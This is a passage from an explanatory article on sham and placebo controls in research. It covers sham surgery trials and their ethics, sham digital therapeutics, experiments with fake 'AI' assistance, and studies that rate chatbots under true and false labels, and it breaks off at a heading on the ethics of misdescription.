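Neither figure estimates the share of all surgery that works, because researchers run sham trials on procedures that somebody already doubts. Appendectomy, for example, has not been tested this way. The 53 trials included no operations that open the abdomen, chest or skull widely. Most dealt with minor conditions, and many used an endoscope, a camera on a tube.

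The trials are also small. The median in the 2014 review was 60 patients, and *The magnitude and temporal changes of response in the placebo arm*, which analysed 47 trials, found a median of 26 in the sham group. With 30 patients in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about half a standard deviation either side of the estimated difference. On the Houston pain scales that is roughly 12 points, more than the 10 that patients would notice. Many of the 27 trials that found no clear difference between surgery and sham could therefore have missed a worthwhile benefit, and few of them can support a claim that the two are equivalent, as Moseley's can.

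Some surgeons and methodologists doubt that sham operations are necessary. *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* compared trials that used a sham with trials that used a non-surgical control such as exercise. The apparent benefit of surgery differed between the two groups by only 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a 10-point pain scale, and the upper end of the interval was 0.7 points. The difference is much smaller than the earlier estimate of 0.56 standard deviations for unblinded patients, though part of the gap may come from comparing different operations in different trials.

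The review soundly concludes that a sham trial is unnecessary when an operation repeatedly fails to beat exercise in open trials. Open trials tend to make surgery look better than it is, so a sham trial is very unlikely to show a benefit they missed, and there is no need to operate on anyone to find out. A sham becomes important when open trials conflict or favour surgery by a small margin.

In vertebroplasty, a doctor injects cement into a fractured vertebra. Unblinded trials had found it better than medical treatment, but sham-controlled trials did not find it better than the sham. Its defenders used the unblinded results to argue against the blinded ones. As Wartolowska and colleagues point out, this ignores the possibility that a placebo effect produced the advantage in the unblinded trials.

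### The ethics of a sham operation

Every incision carries some risk, unlike a sugar pill, which carries almost none. The central ethical objection to sham surgery is that a surgeon harms one person, however slightly, for the benefit of others. Consent alone doesn't answer this objection, because doctors shouldn't do many things even to volunteers.

The known harms of sham surgery are modest, at least in the kinds of operation researchers have tested. In the 2014 review, serious adverse events occurred in the sham group in 18 of the 53 trials and in the surgical group in 22. Many of these events came from the disease itself, such as a bleeding ulcer that bled again. The reviewers traced harm directly to the sham in two trials, both of which the organisers stopped early on safety grounds. Shams that involved implanted material were more likely to go wrong. Reporting was poor, so the true numbers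 may be higher.

Some of the risk of a sham operation comes from keeping patients blinded. In ORBITA-2, sham patients took the same two anti-clotting drugs as patients with new stents, and the sham group had two spontaneous bleeds while on them. Two more major bleeds happened around the time of the procedure. Four patients in the stent group had a heart attack connected with the procedure, compared with none in the sham group.

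One defence of sham surgery is that when nobody knows whether an operation works, the people who get the real one are also taking a risk for an uncertain benefit, and usually a larger risk. Ethicists use the term equipoise for this kind of genuine disagreement among experts, and Wartolowska and colleagues treat it as the condition that justifies a trial. Outside the trial, patients go on having the operation. In Houston, sixty people had three small cuts each as a sham operation, while surgeons were performing more than 650,000 of the real procedures every year. The trial later led to recommendations that limited the procedure mainly to knees with mechanical symptoms such as locking.

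Critics also worry that a surgeon deceives the patient when he calls for instruments he doesn't intend to use. The defence is that the patient agreed beforehand to not knowing, and researchers in recent trials have always told participants that they might receive a sham. Moseley went further and had participants write this out by hand, so that they couldn't easily skim past it. Forty-four per cent refused to take part, which suggests that people understood what they were being offered.

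Organisers can also limit what a sham patient gives up. FIDELITY's patients could ask for another operation after six months. ORBITA-2's team gave patients round-the-clock access to staff, restarted medication when symptoms required it, and told everyone their assignment after 12 weeks. These protections make the later data harder to interpret, because patients who have real surgery after a sham no longer provide a clean comparison. A team planning a trial should therefore measure its main outcome before patients may switch.

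Surgeons still disagree about when a trial can omit a sham operation. In *Surgery for unmeasurable neuropathy to alleviate non-specific upper extremity pain*, a round-table discussion from June 2026, one surgeon, Dr Henry, says that nobody needs a sham trial of insulin for type 1 diabetes, because doctors can measure what insulin does and know what happens without it. Pain with no measurable cause is different. Henry calls sham surgery "disturbingly crude" and dislikes cutting someone's skin only to sew it up again, but concludes that it is the best method surgeons have without better diagnostic tests.

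## Building a sham for an app or an AI tool

A surgeon planning a sham operation can usually identify the step that is supposed to help and leave it out, but the designer of a sham app often can't. For example, an app that treats insomnia with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, may explain how sleep works, recommend a bedtime, ask for a diary entry every morning and send reminders. Any of these might help. Lutz and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands which parts of CBT produce its effects, even when a human therapist delivers it.

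App features that seem incidental can also be therapeutic. Opening an app at the same hour every day adds structure to the day, which clinicians do deliberately when they treat children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). An enjoyable game gives a depressed person something pleasant to do, as therapists do when they schedule pleasant activities for their patients. The designer therefore faces the same trade-off as the surgeon between a convincing sham and an inert one, and must make it without knowing which features are inert.

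Software also has no equivalent of the sedation and headphones in ORBITA-2. App users are awake, read every screen and can look up the product afterwards. In guidance quoted by Lutz and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, says it may be hard to build a control that seems to function but delivers no therapy.

*Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the shams designers have tried into four types. Designers replace the active component with something neutral, remove it without replacing it, substitute an activity that works on something unrelated, or give a weaker dose. Two trials show how substituting an unrelated activity and removing the component can go wrong.

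### A word game for children with ADHD

AKL-T01 is a video game meant to train attention. *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (2020) reports a trial, paid for by the game's maker, of 348 children aged 8 to 12 at 20 American research centres. The researchers randomly assigned 180 of them to play the treatment game for 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The other 168 got a control game in which they connected letters to spell words.

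Scores on the main outcome, a computerised test of attention, rose by an average of 0.93 points with the treatment game and 0.03 with the word game. The estimated difference was 0.88 points (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 1.49), or a little under 0.3 standard deviations. But Lutz and colleagues note that the groups did not differ on ratings of the children's ADHD symptoms.

In *Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics*, Lutz and Ayearst discuss a trial they don't name, but its details match this one. They suspect that the word game helped, because a child who sits down every day to a structured task with a goal and no distractions is already getting something like a treatment for ADHD.

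This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. The researchers had told families that the trial compared two experimental treatments, so parents in both groups may have expected an improvement and reported one. Alternatively, the treatment game may make children better at an attention test without changing how they behave at home. A third group with no game would have helped narrow down the explanations. If those children's symptoms had improved just as much, the researchers could not have attributed the improvement to either game.

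The word game seems to have had no effect on attention test scores. *Testing a Digital Therapeutic for ADHD* lists three trials of AKL-T01 and similar treatments that used a word game as the control, and the control group's attention scores did not improve in any of them (effect sizes from −0.29 to 0.01). A sham can therefore be inert on one outcome and possibly active on another, so a designer has to consider each outcome separately.

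Lutz and colleagues describe a trial of brain-training exercises for schizophrenia in which something similar may have happened. The control group played ordinary computer games such as solitaire and checkers for the same amount of time. The exercises did not do significantly better than the games on the main measure of thinking skills, and the investigators did not discuss whether the games might have improved those skills too.

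### A timer for people with schizophrenia

PEAR-004 was a smartphone app that taught coping skills in ten areas, including sleep, stress and hearing voices. Ghaemi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2022), in *A Smartphone-Based Intervention as an Adjunct to Standard-of-Care Treatment for Schizophrenia*, randomly assigned 112 patients at six American sites to use this app or a sham for 12 weeks, in addition to their usual treatment. Everyone downloaded the same program, and an access code unlocked one version or the other. Both versions sent notifications at 11 a.m., 4 p.m. and 9 p.m. The sham contained little more than a clock showing how much longer the app would be available.

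Patients used the app and the sham on about the same number of days (62 and 64 on average). But the median time spent in the app was roughly four times that in the sham, so the sham did not control for time spent using an app.

Ghaemi and colleagues describe the blinding as partial. Lutz and Ayearst, again without naming the trial, report that 38 per cent of the sham group and 78 per cent of the treatment group correctly identified what they had. Some of the 78 per cent may have guessed correctly out of hope rather than from anything they noticed, which a blinding index takes into account. Even so, the treatment group was clearly more likely to believe it had the real app, and this difference favoured the app.

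The real app still did no better than the sham. Clinicians who did not know the assignments scored symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210, where lower is better. Scores fell by 2.6 points with the app and 5.3 with the sham, a difference of 2.7 in the sham's favour (90 per cent interval 0.1 to 5.4). The imperfect blinding should have favoured the app, so it can't explain this result. Depression scores were better with the app at eight weeks, but that advantage had gone by week 12.

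In interviews after the trial, patients described the sham as useful. Looking at the timer drew their attention away from the voices and back to the present moment, and several who had few social contacts found the notifications meaningful. The sham may therefore have had an effect of its own, even though it may have been too simple to fool everyone. Without an untreated group, we can't tell how much of the 5.3 points came from the timer rather than ordinary recovery after a flare-up. Ghaemi and colleagues remark that if they had used a waiting list as the control, they might have concluded that the app had a mild benefit.

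CONVOKE, a later trial of a different schizophrenia app, used a fuller sham. According to the protocol, *Effectiveness, Engagement, and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* (2025), the control app kept some of the educational material about the illness and asked patients to check in every day. It left out the therapeutic exercises, such as setting goals and challenging defeatist beliefs. The organisers told the 457 participants that they would receive one of two treatments under investigation, either of which might or might not work, and called both "the study app". Trial designers call this blinding to the hypothesis. Because participants aren't told that one app is a sham, those who find their app thin have less reason to conclude that they were given a sham.

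Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a trade publication, reports that symptoms such as lack of motivation and pleasure improved by 6.8 points with the app and 4.2 with the control after 16 weeks, which it describes as a 62 per cent relative improvement. By coincidence, the control group's improvement was also 62 per cent of the treated group's, so the same percentage could be used to emphasise how well the sham did. The difference of 2.6 points is a better measure of the app's benefit over the control. It may slightly understate the whole app's effect, since the educational material could have helped the control group.

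### How much people improve on a digital sham

Hosono and colleagues pooled 32 trials with 5,311 participants. Each trial used a digital sham and measured generalised anxiety (persistent worry about many things at once). Participants given a sham improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.38).

The paper calls this a placebo effect, but the figure is the change from before to after within the sham groups, so it includes natural course and regression to the mean. In the trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled, untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations. Those patients had other conditions, so the comparison is rough, but digital shams may have added very little to what would have happened anyway. However, the method may have produced a low figure. Where a trial had only secondary measures of anxiety and reported several, Hosono and colleagues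 chose the one with the smallest change.

The improvement varied with the type of sham, whether participants had a psychiatric disorder, and how anxious they were at the start. Regression to the mean alone would produce a link with starting anxiety. Because of this variation, 0.28 is a poor guess for any particular sham, and a pilot with the kind of participants the trial will recruit will give a better one.

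### AI helpers that did nothing

A sham AI can be much simpler to build than a sham therapy, because researchers only have to tell participants that software is helping them. This works when the supposed help would happen out of sight, as when a program adjusts the difficulty of a task or steadies a cursor. It wouldn't work for a chatbot, because users would immediately notice that their questions went unanswered. Researchers who study chatbots relabel a working one instead.

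Kosch and colleagues asked people online to unscramble words. In their first experiment they recruited 369 people and analysed 255, after excluding those who failed a quiz on the instructions or solved almost none of the puzzles. They told one group that the software would make the puzzles easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. They told another that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and choose puzzles to suit their stress level. They told the rest that they would get no support. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order. The second experiment (100 recruited, 75 analysed) kept only the webcam story, and each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without. Before the AI round, participants solved five puzzles, supposedly to calibrate it.

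Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed data from 64. A letter flashed for a twentieth of a second, and the participant pressed a key to say which of two letters it had been. Each person did this 400 times. In half the trials, participants read on the screen that an AI was active and was adjusting the pace to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers supposedly measured. In the other half, they read that the AI was inactive. The pace was random throughout. The researchers also told about half the participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and told the rest that it had made both worse and was unreliable.

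Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students use an ordinary office mouse to click on targets of different sizes and at different distances, 675 clicks each. In varying order, the students used the mouse plain, with "predictive AI" that supposedly corrected jerky movements, and with a "biosensor" that supposedly tuned the cursor to their pulse and sweat. The researchers staged a small set-up error to make the predictive version believable. For the biosensor, they strapped a dummy device to each student's left hand and asked the students to take off their watches.

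| Experiment | Expected performance | Self-report afterwards | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | Higher with the error-based story, not clearly with the webcam story | Own performance rated higher with the error-based story only | No clear difference: 71% correct (error-based), 68% (webcam), 71% (no support) |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | Higher: 24 of 40 puzzles with "AI", 21 without | Own performance rated higher with "AI" | No difference: 61% correct in both |
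| Kloft and colleagues | Higher with "AI", whatever its reputation | Still higher, but less so for speed | Slightly better: 604 against 611 milliseconds, 90.1% against 89.4% correct |
| von Felten and colleagues | Higher: 5.6 out of 7 for both "AI" mice, 3.6 for the plain one | No clear difference in workload or usability | No clear difference in speed or errors |

### What people expected

Telling people that an AI will help them usually raises their expectations, and the effect seems larger when they can compare versions. The webcam story had no clear effect on expectations in the first puzzle experiment, where each person used only one version, but it had a strong effect in the second, where everyone used both. (The paper's introduction says both stories raised expectations in the first experiment, but only the error-based one did so significantly.) An office that lets staff try a tool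 with the AI switched on and then off is using the design in which the AI label seems to affect expectations most.

People also don't check whether a tool works the way they were told it does. In the first puzzle experiment, the group given the error-based story could have tested it by noticing whether an easier puzzle followed a mistake. Yet they were more inclined than the no-support group to agree that the difficulty had adapted well (4.3 against 3.5 out of 7).

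Kloft and colleagues conclude that even a bad reputation does not lower expectations of AI, but this is too strong a reading of their results. Participants expected to do better with the AI on, including those who had read that it made people perform worse. However, people who had read this bad description rated the AI's help an estimated half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people who had read the other description, with an interval from a full point lower to roughly equal. With some 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

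Their online follow-up, which analysed data from 90 people, suggests that many participants hadn't taken in the description. Everyone read the negative version, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The half who weren't questioned expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. The half who were questioned expected about 3 more, which is indistinguishable from none, though they still thought the AI would make them somewhat faster. So a warning can lower expectations if people absorb it, though here it left expectations about accuracy roughly neutral rather than negative.

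### What they said later and how they did

The self-reports seem to conflict, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Kosch and colleagues had people rate their performance again after the task, and Kloft and colleagues repeated their earlier questions in the past tense. Someone who has predicted that the AI will speed her up has some reason to say that it did, if only to be consistent. Von Felten and colleagues used standard questionnaires about workload and usability, in which nobody had to confirm a prediction.

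All three teams used the same workload questionnaire, and none found a clear difference on it. In the second puzzle experiment, workload was, if anything, higher with the sham AI (71.8 against 66.8, p = 0.07). This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the questionnaire includes an item on how well people think they performed, and the mouse experiment found no difference on that item either.

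In the mouse experiment, the plain and predictive mice each scored 83 out of 100 for usability, and the biosensor mouse scored 73. The difference was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.02) but not in another that was better suited to the skewed data (p = 0.10). If the drop is real, the strap may have caused it. Props make a sham more believable, but they can also annoy people, and one participant complained of having to concentrate on the hand that wore the strap.

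The interviews gave a different impression from the questionnaires. Most students said they had noticed some AI support, and they described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster". Nobody suspected a trick, even when the interviewer asked about deception. A company that evaluated this mouse by interviewing users would have concluded that the AI worked.

Only Kloft and colleagues found any gain in measured performance, and it was tiny. Responses were 7 milliseconds faster with the AI "on", while practice made them 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves of the session. A statistical model of the responses suggested that people took in information a little faster and were slightly more careful before answering. The gain was much the same whether or not people believed in the AI. Ten of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had not believed in it, and 27 said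 they had believed only partly. Kloft and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is robust. It might equally mean that something other than belief produced the gain, or that people misreported their earlier beliefs. The researchers asked about belief only after revealing that the AI was a sham.

The mouse experiment was too small to settle whether such a gain exists. Von Felten and colleagues chose 28 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, here about half a standard deviation. The speed gain in the letter task was 0.12 standard deviations, and a simple comparison of two conditions would need about 550 people to detect that reliably. Their result makes a large benefit from the label unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The second puzzle experiment gives somewhat firmer evidence of no effect on accuracy. The researchers calculated that the data favoured "no difference"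 over "some difference" by nearly 8 to 1.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). The researchers didn't randomly assign those expectations, so they may not have caused the better scores. The mouse experiment found no such pattern.

None of these experiments included a working AI, so they measure the effect of the description alone. To test a real tool, a researcher has to run it alongside the sham, as Kloft and colleagues recommend.

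### Choosing a sham

Building a good sham takes months of work and often a separate feasibility study, according to Lutz and Ayearst, who have worked on nearly a dozen digital shams between them. For low-risk tools, they would put more weight on engagement and on benefit in ordinary use. Lutz and colleagues take a similar view and suggest stricter controls for riskier or more novel products. This approach is sensible for deciding whether to offer people a harmless app, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether the AI in a product does anything, because results from ordinary use can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of everything around it.

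Suppose that a company wants to test a tool that sorts employees' email by importance.

1. **List the suspected active components.** The AI's ranking is the obvious one. But the tool also puts coloured labels on messages, and it sends a morning summary that gets people to deal with email at a fixed time. Lutz and colleagues advise searching earlier research for evidence that any such feature works by itself, and publishing the reasons for keeping or dropping each one.

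2. **Remove one component and keep the rest.** Here the sham keeps the labels and the summary but not the AI's ranking. If a sham lacks several things, the result applies to all of them together. In one insomnia trial that Lutz and colleagues describe, the control program lacked both the core CBT content and the recommended sleep times, so either could explain a difference. The replacement also has to be harmless. A sham that shuffled the inbox at random might bury an urgent message, and the real tool would then look good only because the sham was bad. Shuffling messages that arrived within the same hour would be safer.

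3. **Match time and credibility.** Both versions should send the same prompts and take up about the same time, and the company should log actual use to check. It also has to decide what to tell people. "You may get a fake" is franker. "We are comparing two versions" protects a thin sham better, but it may raise reported benefits in both groups. Everyone should hear the same wording, and the report should quote it. Asking people what they expect once they have seen their version, but before they have used it much, will show whether the two versions are equally credible.

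4. **Pilot the guesses.** A few employees use each version for several days, since a flaw that nobody notices in ten minutes may be obvious by Thursday. Then the company asks which version they think they had, how sure they are and what gave it away. The last answer is the most useful, because it tells the designer what to fix. The percentages are less so. With 20 people on the sham, the margin of error on the share who guess correctly is about 20 points either way, so a pilot this small catches only gross failures.

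5. **Add a group without the tool if the sham may not be inert.** If the morning summary might help by itself, a third group that handles email as before will show how much the summary and the context effect contribute together. Lutz and colleagues recommend a third group in this situation.

The pilot may also show that employees see through every version of the sham within a week, because they know which of their messages matter and notice when the sorting is useless. The company can then use an active control instead, such as a short course on managing email that takes as much time as learning the tool.

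## Giving users the same assistant under different descriptions

Researchers measure how much a chatbot's reputation adds to its ratings by changing how they describe a working chatbot to users. The fullest method is the balanced placebo design, in which they vary what each person receives independently of what they tell that person about it.

### Vodka bottles and taste tests

The design comes from research on alcohol. In the early 1970s most specialists believed that an alcoholic who drank any alcohol would lose control and keep drinking for physiological reasons. Miller (1995), in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics*, recounts how Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested this in 1973. They asked alcoholics and social drinkers to taste three drinks and rate them on words such as "sweet" and "strong". The ratings were a pretext for measuring how much each person drank. The researchers told two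 groups that the drinks contained alcohol and two groups that they did not, and in each pair only one group actually got alcohol.

People's beliefs about what they were drinking determined how much they drank, whether or not the drink contained alcohol. This was true of both social drinkers and alcoholics, though the effect was larger among alcoholics. A later team repeated the result with dependent drinkers, but found that real alcohol did predict craving in the most severely dependent. In dozens of other studies that followed, belief generally affected aggression, humour, sexual arousal and anxiety, while the amount of alcohol mostly determined how badly people did on tests of movement and memory.

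A false description of a drink only works if the drink seems to match it. *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches* details one laboratory's method. Staff mixed fruit juice with water that they poured from a vodka bottle in front of the participant. Out of sight, they also misted the drink with alcohol and floated another 2 millilitres on top. An AI assistant needs a disguise too, because a user may ask it which model it is.

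### Separating the name from the system

Suppose a company has two assistants, A and B, and randomly assigns its employees to four groups. Each group uses one assistant under one name and rates it out of 7. These figures are invented.

| Average rating (invented) | Called A | Called B | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| System B | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Effect of the system | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

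An ordinary survey would include only the two truthful groups, A called A and B called B, and would find that A leads by 1.0. In the other two groups, system A loses 0.8 points when the company calls it B, and system B gains 0.8 when the company calls it A. Under the same name, the two systems' ratings differ by only 0.2. So 0.8 of the lead comes from the name and 0.2 from the system. The 0.8 still includes both a context effect and response bias.

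Medical researchers do the same subtraction with drugs. Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues (2010), in *Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, gave 180 adults either 300 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo. Each person took the same thing twice, once described as caffeine and once as placebo. The researchers estimated the effect of the drug alone by comparing caffeine with placebo when both were described as placebo, and the effect of the description alone by comparing the placebo's effects under the two descriptions.

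The four groups can also reveal an interaction, where the name affects one system's score more than the other's. A famous name might, for example, make a good answer look brilliant and a poor answer look disappointing. Hammami and colleagues point out that ordinary trials assume there is no such interaction. Suppose that B called A had scored 5.2 and the other three groups had scored the same as before. Using the name A instead of B would then add 0.8 to system A's score but only 0.2 to system B's. Using system A instead of B would add 0.8 under the name A and 0.2 under the name B. The open gap would still be 1.0, but there would be no single correct way to divide it between the name and the system, so the honest course would be to publish all four scores.

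Researchers sometimes leave out one of the four groups. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* describes an experiment that, for ethical reasons, had no group that drank alcohol without knowing it. The paper argues that the remaining groups are enough to separate the physical effects of alcohol from the psychological ones. That holds only if the two kinds of effect don't interact. In the second version of the example, a company that left out "A called B" would credit the system with 0.8 and the name with 0.2. If it left out "B called A" instead, it would credit the system with 0.2 and the name with 0.8. *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects* compares four designs from caffeine research, and only the one with all four combinations can estimate an interaction.

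Detecting small differences still takes large groups. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each group has 50 people, the 95 per cent margin on the average effect of the name, or of the system, is about 0.4 points either way. The company would clearly detect the name's 0.8-point effect but could not tell the system's 0.2-point effect from zero. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 216 people in each group. The margin on the interaction is twice as wide, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many people.

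### Six models under true and false descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues published a test of this kind on chatbots, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, in July 2026. They recruited 162 American online workers and used three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three Anthropic models (versions of Claude 3, 3.5 and 4). They ranked each company's models as bottom, middle or top tier, then paired every true tier with every described tier. This gave nine combinations per company and 18 in all, with nine people in each.

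Each participant first saw a page introducing the model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants saw an accurate page. Another third were "oversold", meaning that the page described a higher tier than the model they would use, and the rest were "undersold". Everyone then did three tasks with the model, for at least five minutes each:

- getting it to produce an image as close as possible to a target picture;
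- writing a message to apply for a sales job;
- inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. For C, R, T and W, one participant submitted "Cats Request Tuna Weekends".

Participants rated the model before and after the tasks on two questionnaires.

| Average rating before use | Undersold | Accurate | Oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 3.96 | 4.05 | 4.21 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 4.79 | 5.33 | 5.46 |

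Ratings from oversold and undersold participants differed by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. Most of the difference in perceived intelligence came from underselling. Oversold participants rated the model only slightly higher than participants who saw an accurate page did, and chance could explain that difference.

Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. They made six comparisons of these early ratings, so a simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. The difference in intelligence ratings easily meets that threshold (p = 0.0009), but the difference in usefulness ratings does not (p = 0.029).

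The paper describes users filling in the first questionnaires before they saw the introductory page. If that was the real order, the page can't have caused the differences in the table. But the description is probably loosely worded, because the rest of the paper treats these ratings as a reaction to the page, and a gap this large in perceived intelligence would rarely arise by chance.

The model people actually used affected the quality of their work, but its description had no clear effect. GPT-5 graded every piece of work, and each step up in true tier raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations. The alcohol studies found a similar division, in which people's beliefs about what they had drunk affected their opinions, while the alcohol itself affected their performance. However, this experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the description on the work. The 95 per cent interval for oversold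 against undersold participants, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about 0.2 standard deviations worse to 0.8 better.

The grader, GPT-5, is another weak point. Its scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the average of three human raters, about the same as the raters had with one another. This comparison makes GPT-5 look slightly better than it is, because an average of three people's ratings is less erratic than one person's and so easier to match. Agreement was good for the images (0.58) but poor for the messages (0.17) and the phrases (0.16). Yet better models produced clearly better work only on the messages and phrases, since the same image generator drew every picture. GPT-5 was also one of the six models, so it graded some of its own work. Better models very likely help people write better messages, but these scores are weak evidence of how much.

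### Whether the gap lasted

The paper's main claim is that the gap in opinion narrowed over the three tasks but did not close, so the description still affected users' ratings at the end. As evidence, it reports that oversold participants lowered their ratings after use and undersold participants raised theirs. But the same changes would occur if the gap had closed completely. To show that the gap lasted, the researchers would have to compare the groups' ratings after use, but they report tests only of the ratings before use and of how much each person's rating changed.

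Comparing oversold and undersold participants after use would not settle it either. A top-tier model cannot be oversold in this design, nor a bottom-tier one undersold, so two-thirds of the oversold participants were using the weakest models and two-thirds of the undersold participants were using the strongest. Any difference between the groups after use would combine the effect of the description with the effect of the model's real quality. The fair comparison is between people who read that they had a top, middle or bottom model, regardless of which they really had. Each of those groups has 54 people and the same mix of true models, so the data could answer the question.

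A finding about how people worked has the same problem. On the phrase task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and kept closer to the model's wording. Undersold participants wrote longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description, but people using a weak model may send more messages because its suggestions aren't funny.

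They also looked for what predicted a change of opinion. The quality of a participant's work did not predict it, although a noisy grader makes any such link hard to find. Opinions improved among people who said the model had exceeded their expectations and among those who had grown more confident in working with it. The first link tells us little, since saying that a model exceeded your expectations is almost the same as saying that you now think better of it.

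The paper therefore advises companies not to oversell AI tools to their staff, because satisfaction may fall. Ratings did fall among oversold users, but if the gap lasted, as the paper claims, those users still ended up more satisfied than the undersold ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that describing a tool honestly produces higher ratings, though there are other good reasons to do so. It also covered a single session, and an employee who uses an assistant every day for three months may forget how her company introduced it.

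### One chatbot with two labels

Some researchers test only one system under two labels. This measures the effect of the label, but it can't measure the difference between systems or whether the label's effect depends on the system.

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer gave 365 British participants a choice between two versions of a fictional model called GREGALE, both of which were actually GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One version was labeled with five stars out of five for performance and the other with three. About half the participants also saw energy grades, an F for the five-star version and a B for the three-star version.

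Fewer than 5 per cent of people chose the three-star version without the energy grades, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw them. Among the 173 people who saw the grades, the 105 who chose five stars reported a median satisfaction of 6.00, compared with 5.33 for the 68 who chose three. The five-star group also rated the quality of the answers slightly higher (5.33 against 5.00). Both groups sent about the same number of prompts, of about the same length.

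Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, and it may be one. But the participants chose their own labels, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who gives up two stars to save energy may be less impressed by AI in general, or may rate more harshly. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by analyzing only people who saw the energy grades, but those people had still chosen their own labels.

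The experiment randomly assigned only whether a person saw the energy grades. If the three-star label lowers satisfaction by about 0.67 points, and the grades led an extra 35 per cent of people to choose it, then average satisfaction should be roughly 0.2 points lower among everyone who saw the grades than among those who didn't. That comparison would be free of self-selection, although the grades might also affect satisfaction directly, such as by making people who chose the F-rated version feel guilty. A simpler remedy is to assign the labels at random.

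In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 participants each try two chatbots, one labelled "old" and the other "new". The chatbots worked identically and otherwise differed only in superficial features such as colour and font. The researchers balanced the order and which design had which label across participants.

Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6 per cent higher than the other one. This gap would appear even if the label "new" had no effect, because people who prefer one of two identical chatbots for its colour will also tend to rate it higher. The paper's introduction nevertheless presents the gap as an example of labels inflating ratings.

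The same people also compared pairs of identical search engines, mice and keyboards. The "new" label did raise ratings of the search engine, by up to 7.1 per cent. Participants missed 9.7 per cent fewer targets with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2 per cent fewer errors with the "new" keyboard. (In the sham AI experiment with an office mouse, a label made no clear difference to errors, but there were only 28 participants.) Up to 77 per cent of people preferred the version marked "new", but that is the highest share among the four kinds of device, so it may not be the figure for chatbots.

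Some of this preference may be politeness. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell and others in which participants favoured whichever of two identical options they believed the researcher had made. Labelling an option "new" in a laboratory similarly hints that the researcher made it.

### When "AI" is the less flattering label

The labels above compare a better or newer tool with a worse or older one. When the alternative is a human author, the label "AI" can lower a rating.

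Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, tested all four combinations of source and label. They took health questions that human professionals had answered and had GPT-4o write alternative answers of similar length and format. Forty readers without medical training each rated their trust in 12 answers, some labeled truthfully and some falsely, and no reader saw the same answer under both labels.

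| Average trust (1–5) | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered trust in the professionals' answers by 0.11 points and in GPT-4o's answers by 0.14. Readers trusted GPT-4o's answers more under either label, by 0.22 to 0.25 points. The label and the text have opposite effects on trust here, unlike in the invented example. With truthful labels, GPT-4o leads by only 0.11 points, so an open comparison would hide about half of its advantage. The p-values in the paper's table and text differ (0.01 and below 0.001 for the label, below 0.001 and 0.024 for the true author), but all are below the usual threshold. These ratings don't show which answers were medically correct, because the readers could not judge that.

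Sun and colleagues also tracked readers' eye movements. Readers looked more at the answer when it was labeled "AI" and more at the label when it was labeled "human". The lower trust may therefore partly reflect closer reading, not just prejudice.

Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, found a similar pattern without lying to anyone. They showed people human and AI answers to popular questions, and told only half the participants the source of each answer. People generally preferred the AI answers, but much less so when they knew the source. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which people thought less of Airbnb profiles and translations when they heard that AI had been involved.

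The penalty doesn't always appear. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), participants rated human and AI texts as about equally competent and trustworthy, even when it was obvious that a text came from ChatGPT. Differences between readers may explain some of the disagreement. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Li and others that found that disclosing AI use lowers the average quality rating and spreads the ratings out, because some readers become very critical and others don't care. An average penalty of 0.13 points could mean that everyone marks the text down slightly, or that one reader in ten marks it down by more than a point, so researchers should publish the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

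### The ethics of misdescription

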